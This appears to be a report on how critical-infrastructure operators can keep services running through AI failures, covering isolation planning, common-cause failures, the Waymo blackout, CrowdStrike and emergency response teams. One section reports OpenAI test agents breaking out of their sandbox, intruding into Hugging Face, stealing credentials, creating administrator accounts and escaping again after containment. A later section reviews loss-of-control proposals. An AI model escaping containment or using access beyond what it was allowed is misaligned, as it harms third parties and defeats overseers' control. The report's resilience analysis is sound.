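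In its *CI Fortify* initiative on cyberattacks (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, advises operators to be able to cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. It warns that staff will probably have to do by hand whatever an automated process did across the severed links. CISA adopted the initiative in May 2026 and asks American operators to plan for "weeks to months" of isolation, identify critical customers such as nearby military bases, and practise switching to manual operation.

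Isolation would also test whether a plant can run without an AI system hosted in a vendor's cloud. The plant loses that system when the operator cuts the connection, so a plant that can run isolated for three months can also run without the AI. Isolation wouldn't test this for an AI system installed on site, because that system would keep running. Three months is too long for emergency shifts, so the utility with 22 operators in the staffing example would have to manage with four posts.

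In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), CISA and other partners published a joint guide with steps for achieving this aim. Operators should state the minimum service as a number, such as megawatts or gallons a day. They should then plan to cut connections in stages, starting with remote workers' access and ending with complete isolation, and decide in advance what triggers each stage. The agencies recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing all vital systems together, since testing one at a time can miss dependencies. They expect that operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

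The agencies accept that complete isolation may be impossible at sites that depend on the internet or are spread over a wide area. Isolation also carries risks, because an isolated system misses security updates. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), sees the initiative as a sign that operators will increasingly have to be able to maintain essential services in such conditions. CISA has begun assessing whether individual operators can do so. In May, the first assessments were still a pilot, and the regional offices that are to support them had lost staff through layoffs and departures.

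### Proving the fallback before giving an AI control

An operator could show that its staff can run the service manually before it lets an AI system control equipment. The strongest reason to do this first is that a manual fallback gets harder to build later. Once the AI system is running, the operator leaves posts empty, experienced staff retire and the network takes on more load. If a test of the fallback then fails, managers must either give up the savings and hire staff or run without a fallback.

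A convincing test would last several days, include nights and a weekend, and use only the people and equipment that would be available in a real failure. The operator would record how long the crews take to steady the plant, how much overtime they work, and whether the service stays above its minimum. The crews would do best in the first test because they would still be used to manual work, so the operator would have to repeat the test, especially after cutting staff or raising the plant's output.

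For a utility, the obvious objection is cost. CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) quotes CISA's Andersen as acknowledging that resilience begins "with planning and investing", and the joint guide also expects isolation to take time and money. A utility that keeps all its old operators pays for both the AI system and the people it was meant to replace. In the staffing example, 32 extra operators at €70,000 each would cost about €2.2 million a year. If a long AI failure happened once in 20 years, the extra staff would have to prevent about €45 million of harm each time to justify their cost. The expense might be reasonable for a city's only water supply, but not for a small works with a neighbour that can take over.

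Full staffing is also the most expensive way to build a fallback. If only 11 of the 22 remaining operators can run the works by hand, training the other 11 would raise the number of posts the utility can fill for a few weeks from three to seven. This would cost much less than hiring. A conventional controller that holds a safe dose could make seven posts enough. A larger storage tank would give the team more time before customers noticed a mistake.

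Some uses of AI, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, would fail any test of manual operation because people could never do the work. Refusing to use AI there would make sense only if the alternative were safer, and a grid without fast automatic balancing may well be less safe. For these uses, the operator could test whether a simpler automatic controller keeps the equipment within its limits. If people could do the work but the test shows that the shift team can't yet take over, the operator can let the AI system recommend settings and have the team issue the commands until a later test succeeds.

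## When one fault hits many sites at once

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables many systems or sites at once, so neighbouring utilities may have no staff to lend. It overwhelms response teams because managers usually size them for failures that happen at different times.

In a hypothetical example, 100 waterworks each have one AI failure a year, and each failure takes one specialist a day to fix. If the failures are independent, a team of three specialists will face more than it can handle on only about one day in 15 years. If a faulty update disables all 100 AI systems overnight, the same team will need more than a month to fix them all.

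Backup equipment suffers from the same problem. Suppose a controller and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month. The chance that both fail is one in a million if their failures are independent. Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor, β, for the share of failures that come from a common cause. If p is the chance that one controller fails, then

P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

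With β at 5 percent, the result is about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the figure for independent failures. Engineers estimate β from operating records, but few such records exist for learned controllers.

AI is likely to raise β. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a storm that muddies several rivers can expose those weaknesses at many water treatment works on the same day. A cloud outage or a faulty update can also disable the AI at many sites at once. The affected sites then all call the same vendor, which has no more engineers available than usual.

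### How a backlog builds up

Even brief requests for help can overwhelm a team if they arrive together. Suppose remote staff who assist a driverless fleet clear 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. An outage brings 500 requests in five minutes. The staff clear 100 in that time, which leaves a backlog of 400. New requests then fall back to 10 a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear:

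time to clear = backlog / (requests cleared per minute − new requests per minute)

The table changes one assumption at a time. A car whose request arrives at the end of the five minutes waits the longest.

| Case | Backlog after five minutes | Longest wait | Further time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 300 | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
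| Half as many requests in the surge | 150 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 18 requests a minute in normal times, not 10 | 400 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |

The team in the last row would look efficient on an ordinary day because it has little idle time, but it would need more than three hours to recover. If new requests stay above 20 a minute, for example because each car soon reaches another dark traffic light, the backlog keeps growing until somebody takes cars off the road.

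### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

The closest real case with AI in control occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. AI drives the cars, but when it is uncertain whether to proceed, it can request confirmation from remote staff, and the car waits until somebody answers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is one for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need confirmation at the same time.

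Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some also sent requests for confirmation, and so many arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. No software had crashed, and each request was reasonable on its own.

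The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars have no notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders; Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
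| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo counted 829 cars in the blacked-out area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The company stresses that not all of them happened at dark traffic lights and that ordinary congestion caused some.

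The city objected most to the hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. They were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. During a fire in Chinatown, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. The outage therefore overwhelmed two of Waymo's teams, the one that helps cars and the one that talks to emergency services.

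San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city thinks the true number was higher, because staff put their duties before record-keeping, and says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The city's records support his view, because dispatchers were calling the hotline about three hours before the suspension.

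Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate request.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so it can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, after which cars there send fewer confirmation requests. In the queue example, halving the requests shortened the longest wait as much as doubling the staff did. But humans then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the change is safe only if the cars handle dark junctions well on their own.

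At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car. Since 1 July, a California law has required driverless-car companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco also wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

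### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Wang (2026) wrote in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

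Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026), but Baidu had still not commented on the cause four weeks later. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a cloud or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" in every car. This is speculation, but it would explain why so many cars stopped together. Stopping may be reasonable when one car malfunctions on a quiet street, but 100 cars stopping in traffic can block roads across a city.

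China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles in April. Regulators gradually resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. To prepare, the company had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre, limited where passengers could hail cars, and provided a team that could take manual control of stuck ones. Several cars then ran out of battery power, so even additional remote staff could not have moved them. Traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them for two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

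In the same article, Koopman says that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble and so do not request help. A short queue of requests may therefore falsely reassure remote staff.

On 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic. Waymo could act early because it had a forecast, but nobody has a forecast for a substation fire.

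### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty update to conventional software caused a much larger common-cause failure on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent a file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file made the software read a data field that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services.

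CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had kept crashing at startup before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each of these machines in a special mode and delete the file, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. If half of the 8.5 million affected machines had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repair would have taken about a million hours, or more than 600 working years.

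Many companies ran an older, proven version of CrowdStrike's software to avoid bad releases, but this did not protect them because CrowdStrike sent this kind of file to every version at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them. An operator of AI-controlled equipment should check whether its vendor can change the model's settings or data without going through the operator's own tests.

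### The American outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, many Americans suspected that the ground stop of 13 November and failures at Microsoft, several large banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a single cause. The evidence supports some explanations much better than others.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity disrupted Microsoft's email and Teams for nearly 24 hours | Microsoft | The company's own finding |
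| A software bug disrupted JPMorgan Chase | The bank; an FBI official traced the failure to a software release that day | The fault is fairly clear, but not the reason for the release |
| Hurried security patches caused the bank and NSA outages | A senator's office, and reportedly the banks and the NSA | Plausible, but without a published investigation |
| AI that writes and repairs code overwhelmed older systems | An unnamed industry contact of the Homeland Security secretary | Speculation |

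Microsoft, Chase and the aviation authority did not blame AI in their accounts of the outages, although the Homeland Security secretary suggested it as the cause, according to Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (2026). Officials found no sign of a cyberattack and no proof that the outages were connected, according to eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026).

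A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the bank and NSA outages (*'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). The Washington Sun, citing three sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). Warner himself was more cautious, saying that the evidence "so far" pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems.

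According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), companies are under pressure to patch because AI tools now find software flaws quickly and cheaply. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on patches alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

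If the patching explanation is right, AI found the flaws but did not operate the systems that failed. CrowdStrike sent many organisations the same bad file, whereas here the number of newly found flaws would have pushed them to make risky changes in the same few weeks. Each organisation would then have had its own fault to find, so a repair at one bank would not have helped another.

### What reduces the damage

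Staggered updates are probably the cheapest protection against a fault that appears quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staggering works less well for an AI controller that fails only in unusual conditions. A new dosing model could run well at one of 100 water works during a dry month, be installed at the other 99, and then fail at all of them in the first storm. Engineers would also have to test the model on data from past storms.

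Staggering updates also leaves known security flaws open for longer, and attackers can use AI to exploit them. To reduce this problem, operators can rush only the most urgent patches and stagger the rest. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, 1,363 were known to have been exploited. Attackers could still start exploiting the others.

Buying from different suppliers limits how many sites a single fault can reach. If the 100 water works used two AI systems, 50 each, a bad update to one would disable only half of the works, and the others could lend staff. But three specialists would still need 17 days to repair 50 works, and they would have to know both products. The suppliers may also rent servers from the same cloud company or train their models on similar data. Even programs written separately can share mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy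 Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written independently. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

Machines that can reach a safe state unaided reduce the number of requests, so this is the most valuable remedy for failures that develop within minutes. Designers have to choose a state that is safe for the whole fleet, not just for one machine. A driverless car should pull out of traffic if it can, even without a connection, and keep enough battery power to do so. A water works could switch to a conventional controller that holds a safe dose for a day. If all 100 works could do that, the month-long repair would be expensive but much less dangerous.

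Shared reserve staff help most with slow repairs. In the water works example, 27 extra specialists who arrived after three days would cut the total repair time from more than 33 days to about six. Reserves would do little for the queue of cars. Only 100 requests would remain 30 minutes after the surge ended, so doubling the remote staff then would clear the backlog about seven minutes sooner. Reserves for such a queue have to be ready to join within a minute or two, for example by switching from other duties in the same building.

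A shared reserve saves money only if its members rarely need it at the same time. If ten utilities with the same AI system each count on the same 27 specialists, a fault that hits all ten at once leaves an average of fewer than three specialists per utility. Each utility's emergency plan may look sound by itself, so somebody has to add up how many specialists have been promised across all the plans and decide in advance which sites get help first.

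## Specialist response teams and who commands them

Utilities that rely on outside specialists need to know how soon they can start work and whose orders they will follow. The nuclear industry has the most detailed plans for this, largely because of the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when a tsunami cut off the power for cooling and three reactors melted down. Its teams prepare for damage to conventional plants, not for AI failures.

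### Nuclear teams, from the first minute to the first day

Under American rules, the staff already on shift at a nuclear plant handle the first response. According to the NRC's *RIS 2016-10* (2016), a plant must always have enough staff for this, with clearly defined responsibilities, and must be able to bring in more people in time. A draft staffing table in the NRC's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2* lists one group on shift, a second that responds within 60 minutes and a third that comes later. It includes separate staff to communicate with the regulator and outside agencies, so the shift leader does not have to do so during an accident.

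For heavier equipment, American reactors share two centres, in Memphis and near Phoenix, run by an industry alliance called SAFER. The white paper *National SAFER Response Centers* describes how they work. A plant calls a 24-hour duty officer, and staff reach the control centre within an hour. The first pump or generator should be at the plant within 24 hours of the call. The plan allows about 16 of those hours for trucking, enough to cover 720 miles at 45 miles an hour, and aircraft carry the equipment to more distant plants. The designers kept each item to about 8,000 pounds so that helicopters can carry it from a staging area roughly 25 to 35 miles away if the roads near the plant are blocked.

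SAFER can meet this timetable only because the industry settled most questions beforehand. Every plant has its own delivery plan with approved driving routes, and the hoses and couplings are standardised. SAFER's technicians show the plant's staff how to run the equipment when it arrives. The teams met their objectives in two demonstrations, but they had placed a pump near each plant in advance and simulated much of the journey. World Nuclear News' *US resilience in face of the storm* reported that the control centre also put both equipment centres on standby before an actual hurricane.

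Each centre cost about $40 million to set up and $4 million a year to run, according to GlobeNewswire's *Nuclear Industry Opens Memphis Response Center to Enhance Plant Safety* (2014). Split among 100 reactors, the two centres cost about $800,000 per reactor to set up and $80,000 per reactor a year to run.

France's national force, the Force d'Action Rapide Nucléaire (FARN), brings people as well as equipment. It belongs to the power company EDF and has about 300 staff, with 25 at headquarters and 70 at each of four regional bases (EDF, 2019). Under rules set by ASN, the French nuclear regulator at the time, FARN must start work at a damaged site within 12 hours of mobilisation. Within 24 hours it must be able to relieve the shift crews or have emergency equipment in use. It must also be large enough for a site with six reactors, even after a massive release of radioactivity.

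Inspectors found the force broadly effective in October 2024, but their report, ASN's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection des 16 et 21 octobre 2024* (2024), lists staffing and equipment problems. Relieving the crews at Gravelines, which has six reactors, takes eight qualified managers if planners allow for one blocked convoy. Eight were available in only two of the eight weeks before the inspection. The post of on-call doctor had been vacant for months. All of the force's containers for carrying fuel through floodwater were at the manufacturer for repair because teams had damaged them by filling them with water during training. EDF planned to keep separate sets for training and for emergencies.

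### Mutual aid and national cyber teams

Electricity companies lend each other repair crews after storms. When Hurricane Sandy hit the American east coast in 2012, tens of thousands of workers came from Canada and other parts of the United States. The borrowing company pays. Lending is usually voluntary, so a company that expects trouble of its own can keep its crews. American water utilities have similar networks within each state, and electricity companies have had one for cyber incidents since 2016.

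Mutual aid works well after storms partly because forecasts let crews set out early and partly because poles and wires are much the same everywhere. An AI failure would rarely be forecast. The most useful helper would be a neighbouring utility that runs the same AI system, but it may have been hit by the same fault. A neighbour with a different system is more likely to be available and can still lend operators who know how to treat water by hand.

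National cyber response teams help companies contain an attack, find out what the attacker touched and warn others. They do much of this work remotely. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the national team or authority should respond to an operator's early warning with initial feedback and, on request, advice, within 24 hours where possible. These teams know how to search a network for an intruder, but they will rarely know operational details such as how much coagulant a water treatment plant should add when its river water is muddy.

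### One commander and a few subordinates

A utility that calls in several specialist teams could have several managers giving conflicting orders. American fire services had this problem during California's wildfires of 1970, when agencies used different terms, radio frequencies and chains of command. In response, they developed the Incident Command System, which American emergency services now use for most kinds of disaster.

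One incident commander sets the objectives. As the incident grows, the commander can appoint chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and officers for safety, public information and contact with other organisations. In a small incident, the commander does all of these jobs. Everyone reports to only one person, and each supervisor directs three to seven people, ideally about five.

The limit keeps communication manageable. A commander with five subordinates, each of whom directs five more people, leads a team of 31 with 30 reporting lines. If all 31 had to coordinate directly with one another, they would need 465 lines of communication.

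The first commander is normally the most senior person on the scene, which at a plant means the shift leader. Someone more experienced can take over after a briefing and an announcement to everyone involved. Without that announcement, two people may both believe they are in charge, as happened in the cockpit of Air France 447. SAFER has a formal handover of this kind, from the head of its control centre to the head of the staging area once that area is running.

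A plant's director can stay in command when specialists are brought in. According to the French radiation protection society (SFRP, 2013), the national crisis director mobilises France's nuclear rapid action force (FARN) at the request of the damaged plant's director, who remains responsible for the plant. This is sensible because the director's staff know which valves stick and which rooms flood.

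When an incident involves several organisations with their own legal powers, they can form a unified command. One leader from each agrees on common objectives and a single plan, which one operations chief carries out. Suppose a failed AI system leaves a city with too little treated water. The utility controls the pumps, the health authority decides whether people must boil their water, and the fire service needs pressure in the hydrants. Together they might decide to keep the pipes full of partly treated water and issue a warning. If each decided alone, the utility might close the inlet while the fire service was relying on the hydrants. American nuclear plants divide decisions in a similar way. According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, the company handles the reactor, and state and local authorities decide what the public should do.

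Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined nine disasters in a 2006 article and concluded that the Incident Command System works well among professional responders who have trained in it and know one another, but much less well when unfamiliar organisations have to join in. An AI supplier's engineers would probably not know the system, so a utility would have to include them in its drills.

### What a team can do with hours but not with minutes

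| Team | When it can start | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shift crew | At once | Control of the plant |
| A nuclear plant's on-call staff | About 60 minutes, some later | Engineers, radiation specialists, people to handle calls |
| FARN | Within 12 hours; relief or emergency supply within 24 | Replacement crews, pumps, power |
| SAFER | First item within 24 hours | Heavy equipment and technicians |
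| Mutual aid | Hours to days | Repair crews and operators |
| National cyber team | Often within a day, remotely | Tracing an intruder, warning others |

The fastest outside help in the table takes about an hour. The cascade in Spain and Portugal lasted 84 seconds, and Knight Capital's losses mounted for 45 minutes. At the hypothetical water works, underdosed water reaches the filters 80 minutes after the shift team notices the fault, so an on-call engineer who arrives after 60 minutes has 20 minutes left.

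American nuclear plants plan around these delays in three phases. They rely first on equipment built into the plant, then on portable equipment kept on site, and finally on what SAFER brings. Each phase has to last until the next one is working:

time the current phase can last > travel time of the next team + its set-up time

Suppose the water works has shut down with four hours of water left in its tank. If an engineer arrives after one hour and needs two more to start a conventional controller, the work is finished in time. Operators who arrive from another utility after 12 hours are too late to prevent an interruption.

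They can still make a large difference later. In the earlier staffing example, the utility's 22 operators, each working 60 hours a week, could cover only seven of its ten manual posts, and could keep that up for only a few weeks. Covering all ten at that pace takes 28 people, so six borrowed operators would be enough to keep the whole service running.

### Who belongs in a team for AI failures

Responding to the failure of an AI controller requires people who seldom work together. The shift team knows the process but doesn't understand the model. The supplier's engineers can explain it, though they may never have seen the plant. The table shows a suggested team for an AI-operated waterworks.

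| Role | Task in the first hours | Where the person comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shift leader | Commands, and removes the AI's permission to send commands | On shift |
| Plant operators | Set safe doses and check the water | On shift |
| Control engineer | Confirms that pumps obey manual commands and that sensors are right | On call nearby |
| Model specialist | Compares the model's version, inputs and outputs; says which other outputs to distrust | Supplier or shared team, working remotely |
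| Security analyst | Looks for signs of an attack and preserves the logs | Contractor or shared team, working remotely |
| Liaison officer | Informs the health authority, the regulator and other users of the same AI | On call at head office |

Most people can tolerate being on call one week in six, so each on-call role takes six people. The four roles would take 24, more than the hypothetical utility's entire operator staff. The two remote roles are the obvious ones to share. Ten utilities would need 240 people if each filled all four roles itself, but only 132 if they shared the remote ones.

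Planners of a shared team must decide how many sites it should be able to help at once. SAFER's planners sorted reactors into ten regions and checked how many a single earthquake, storm or flood could affect. They arrived at four, so each centre keeps enough equipment for four reactors, plus a spare of each pump and generator for maintenance. For AI failures, planners would have to count the sites that run the same model, receive the same updates or depend on the same cloud company, instead of the sites in one region. If 60 works use one supplier's dosing model, a team that can help four at once could handle separate failures but not a bad update that reached all 60.

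The model specialist can do little without records. The plant should store the inputs, outputs, commands and model version somewhere that neither the AI system nor a cloud outage can affect, and the utility should be able to open these records without the supplier's help. The supplier's contract should state, in minutes, how quickly a qualified engineer will answer at any hour. It should also let the utility return to an earlier version of the model without asking permission, and say which customers get help first if many call at once.

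Finally, the utility has to write down which steps each person may take without approval. If an engineer who can see the fault needs a director's signature to disconnect the model, waiting for it can delay the response as much as driving to the plant would.

### How Hugging Face stopped an intruder it could not identify

In July 2026, response teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to deal with an intrusion by AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. Its agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for material that would help them with the test. The intrusion did not involve any utility or industrial equipment, but both companies have published unusually detailed accounts of it.

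The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff take a compromised server offline, rebuild it, block the known weaknesses and resume testing | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
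| 11 to 13 July | | Agents read secrets and run commands on production systems until staff cut them off |
| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert; staff start stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The company confirms that they match its own investigation |

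Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It closed the weakness in its data processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). To do this, staff needed to know how the intruder got in and what it had touched. The intruder's identity emerged a week after staff stopped it and four days after the public announcement. OpenAI (2026) confirms that containment was under way before the two companies made the connection.

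A shift team can act on the same principle by removing an AI system's permission to send commands before anyone knows whether a bug, a dirty sensor or an attacker caused the wrong dose. The cause matters later, when engineers decide whether it is safe to switch the AI back on.

Because Hugging Face did not know where the agents came from, it could only protect its own systems. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and its tests kept running. On 19 July, agents in those tests took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's staff then had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

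The response was also slow, though it succeeded in the end. About 58 hours passed between the agents' first reading of secrets from Hugging Face's servers and their last recorded action. Hugging Face credits its AI-assisted monitoring with finding the intrusion, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), nobody combined the warnings from several of its tools or marked them as urgent during the attack. Much of the attack fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

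OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when its on-call staff knew that agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It is now defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause a model, isolate a system or approve a restart. Incident command assigns these decisions in advance. OpenAI had not made them clearly enough despite its expertise, so a small water utility should not assume that they will be obvious during an emergency.

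### What the proposals for AI emergencies cover

Researchers have proposed several plans for AI emergencies, mostly for a general-purpose AI that escapes human control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would detect and handle such threats. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, looks for gaps in preparedness. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal first published in November 2025. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do once control is lost.

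| Proposal | Emergency it addresses | Main measures | Use for an AI-operated plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Loss of control, stolen models, biological weapons | A federal response unit, a staffed hotline, inspectors inside AI companies, drills | Somebody in government to call |
| Somani and colleagues | Loss of control of general-purpose AI | Shared warning signs, escalation rules, fast containment by developers | Clear thresholds for raising the alarm |
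| Zhang and colleagues | Catastrophes caused by the most capable models | Developers commit in advance to safety measures at set capability levels | Little, because it concerns prevention |
| Gruetzemacher | Catastrophic loss of control | Automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, planned escalation against a hostile AI | Automatic limits, and planning for an ordered shutdown |

Wasil and colleagues wrote before most current AI laws existed, so their paper is now mainly useful as a record of what was missing in 2024. But their call for the government to settle which agency is responsible for which kind of AI emergency still applies, since Perez finds that American law does not specify who may halt a running system.

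Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The decision at OpenAI on 27 June is an example, since staff had the facts but no rule requiring them to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen warning signs only in tests, while level 4 can include measurable harm. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and harmed a real company, so it could fit either level. The levels describe how serious the general risk has become, but an on-call engineer needs a narrower rule, such as one to stop any test in which an agent reaches a system outside its assignment.

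Zhang and colleagues say they care more about prevention than response, comparing the two to fire-resistant building codes and fire escapes. They point out that China already has an emergency system with four phases, which are prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that define four levels of severity. Their paper develops only prevention and monitoring, so it has little to offer a response team.

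Gruetzemacher's plan is the closest to engineering practice. It distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems competing for energy faster than people can follow, from cases where an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, it recommends automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like trading halts. AI agents that manage batteries and solar farms could cause such an accident, and grid operators could install these cut-offs now.

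Gruetzemacher also insists on removing the threat before lifting containment, because otherwise everything returns to how it was. OpenAI's experience supports this. In early July its staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests with much the same agents, and within about a day agents found another way out. A water utility takes a similar risk if it reconnects a dosing model after cleaning one sensor, without finding out why the model relied on it.

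In the plan's most severe class, governments would shut down power and production to deprive a hostile AI of resources, and accept catastrophic damage. A utility's response team has the opposite goal, which is to keep the service running. A shutdown order would be an emergency for every water works and hospital on the grid, and its severity would depend on the ability to run without outside power and to carry out a black start. Gruetzemacher recognises this and argues that governments are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if society can survive it.

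### Who has to report, and how fast

Incident reports go to governments, which can warn others and sometimes send help. The deadlines for AI developers come from Zhang and colleagues. The other two rules cover infrastructure operators whether or not they use AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers of the most capable models | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
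| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Large developers | 72 hours |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators of essential services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
| China's cybersecurity reporting measures (2025) | Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour for the more serious incidents |

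The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who do not sign have to show compliance in another way.

A small supplier's dosing model falls outside the first three rules, which apply to the makers of large general-purpose models. If the model poisoned a town's water, the utility would have to inform the health authority but might not have to tell anyone that an AI system was at fault. Other waterworks that use the same model would then learn of the danger only if the utility or the supplier chose to warn them. For an AI failure, that warning is more useful than a report to a ministry, and it should go out within minutes. A supply contract could require such a warning.

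Exceptions for testing can leave another gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report a short list of events, including a loss of control, but only if they happen outside structured testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points this out and notes that the bill's sponsors still cited the intrusion as an example. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill might not have required a report of the incident.

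AI developers can also directly warn the people affected. The response protocol that OpenAI is adding to its emergency plan after the intrusion is meant to settle, among other things, who decides whether to notify them. Utilities could also call a developer's response team when a large model misbehaves, but this would help only if someone with the authority to act answers, even at night.

### AI agents as first responders

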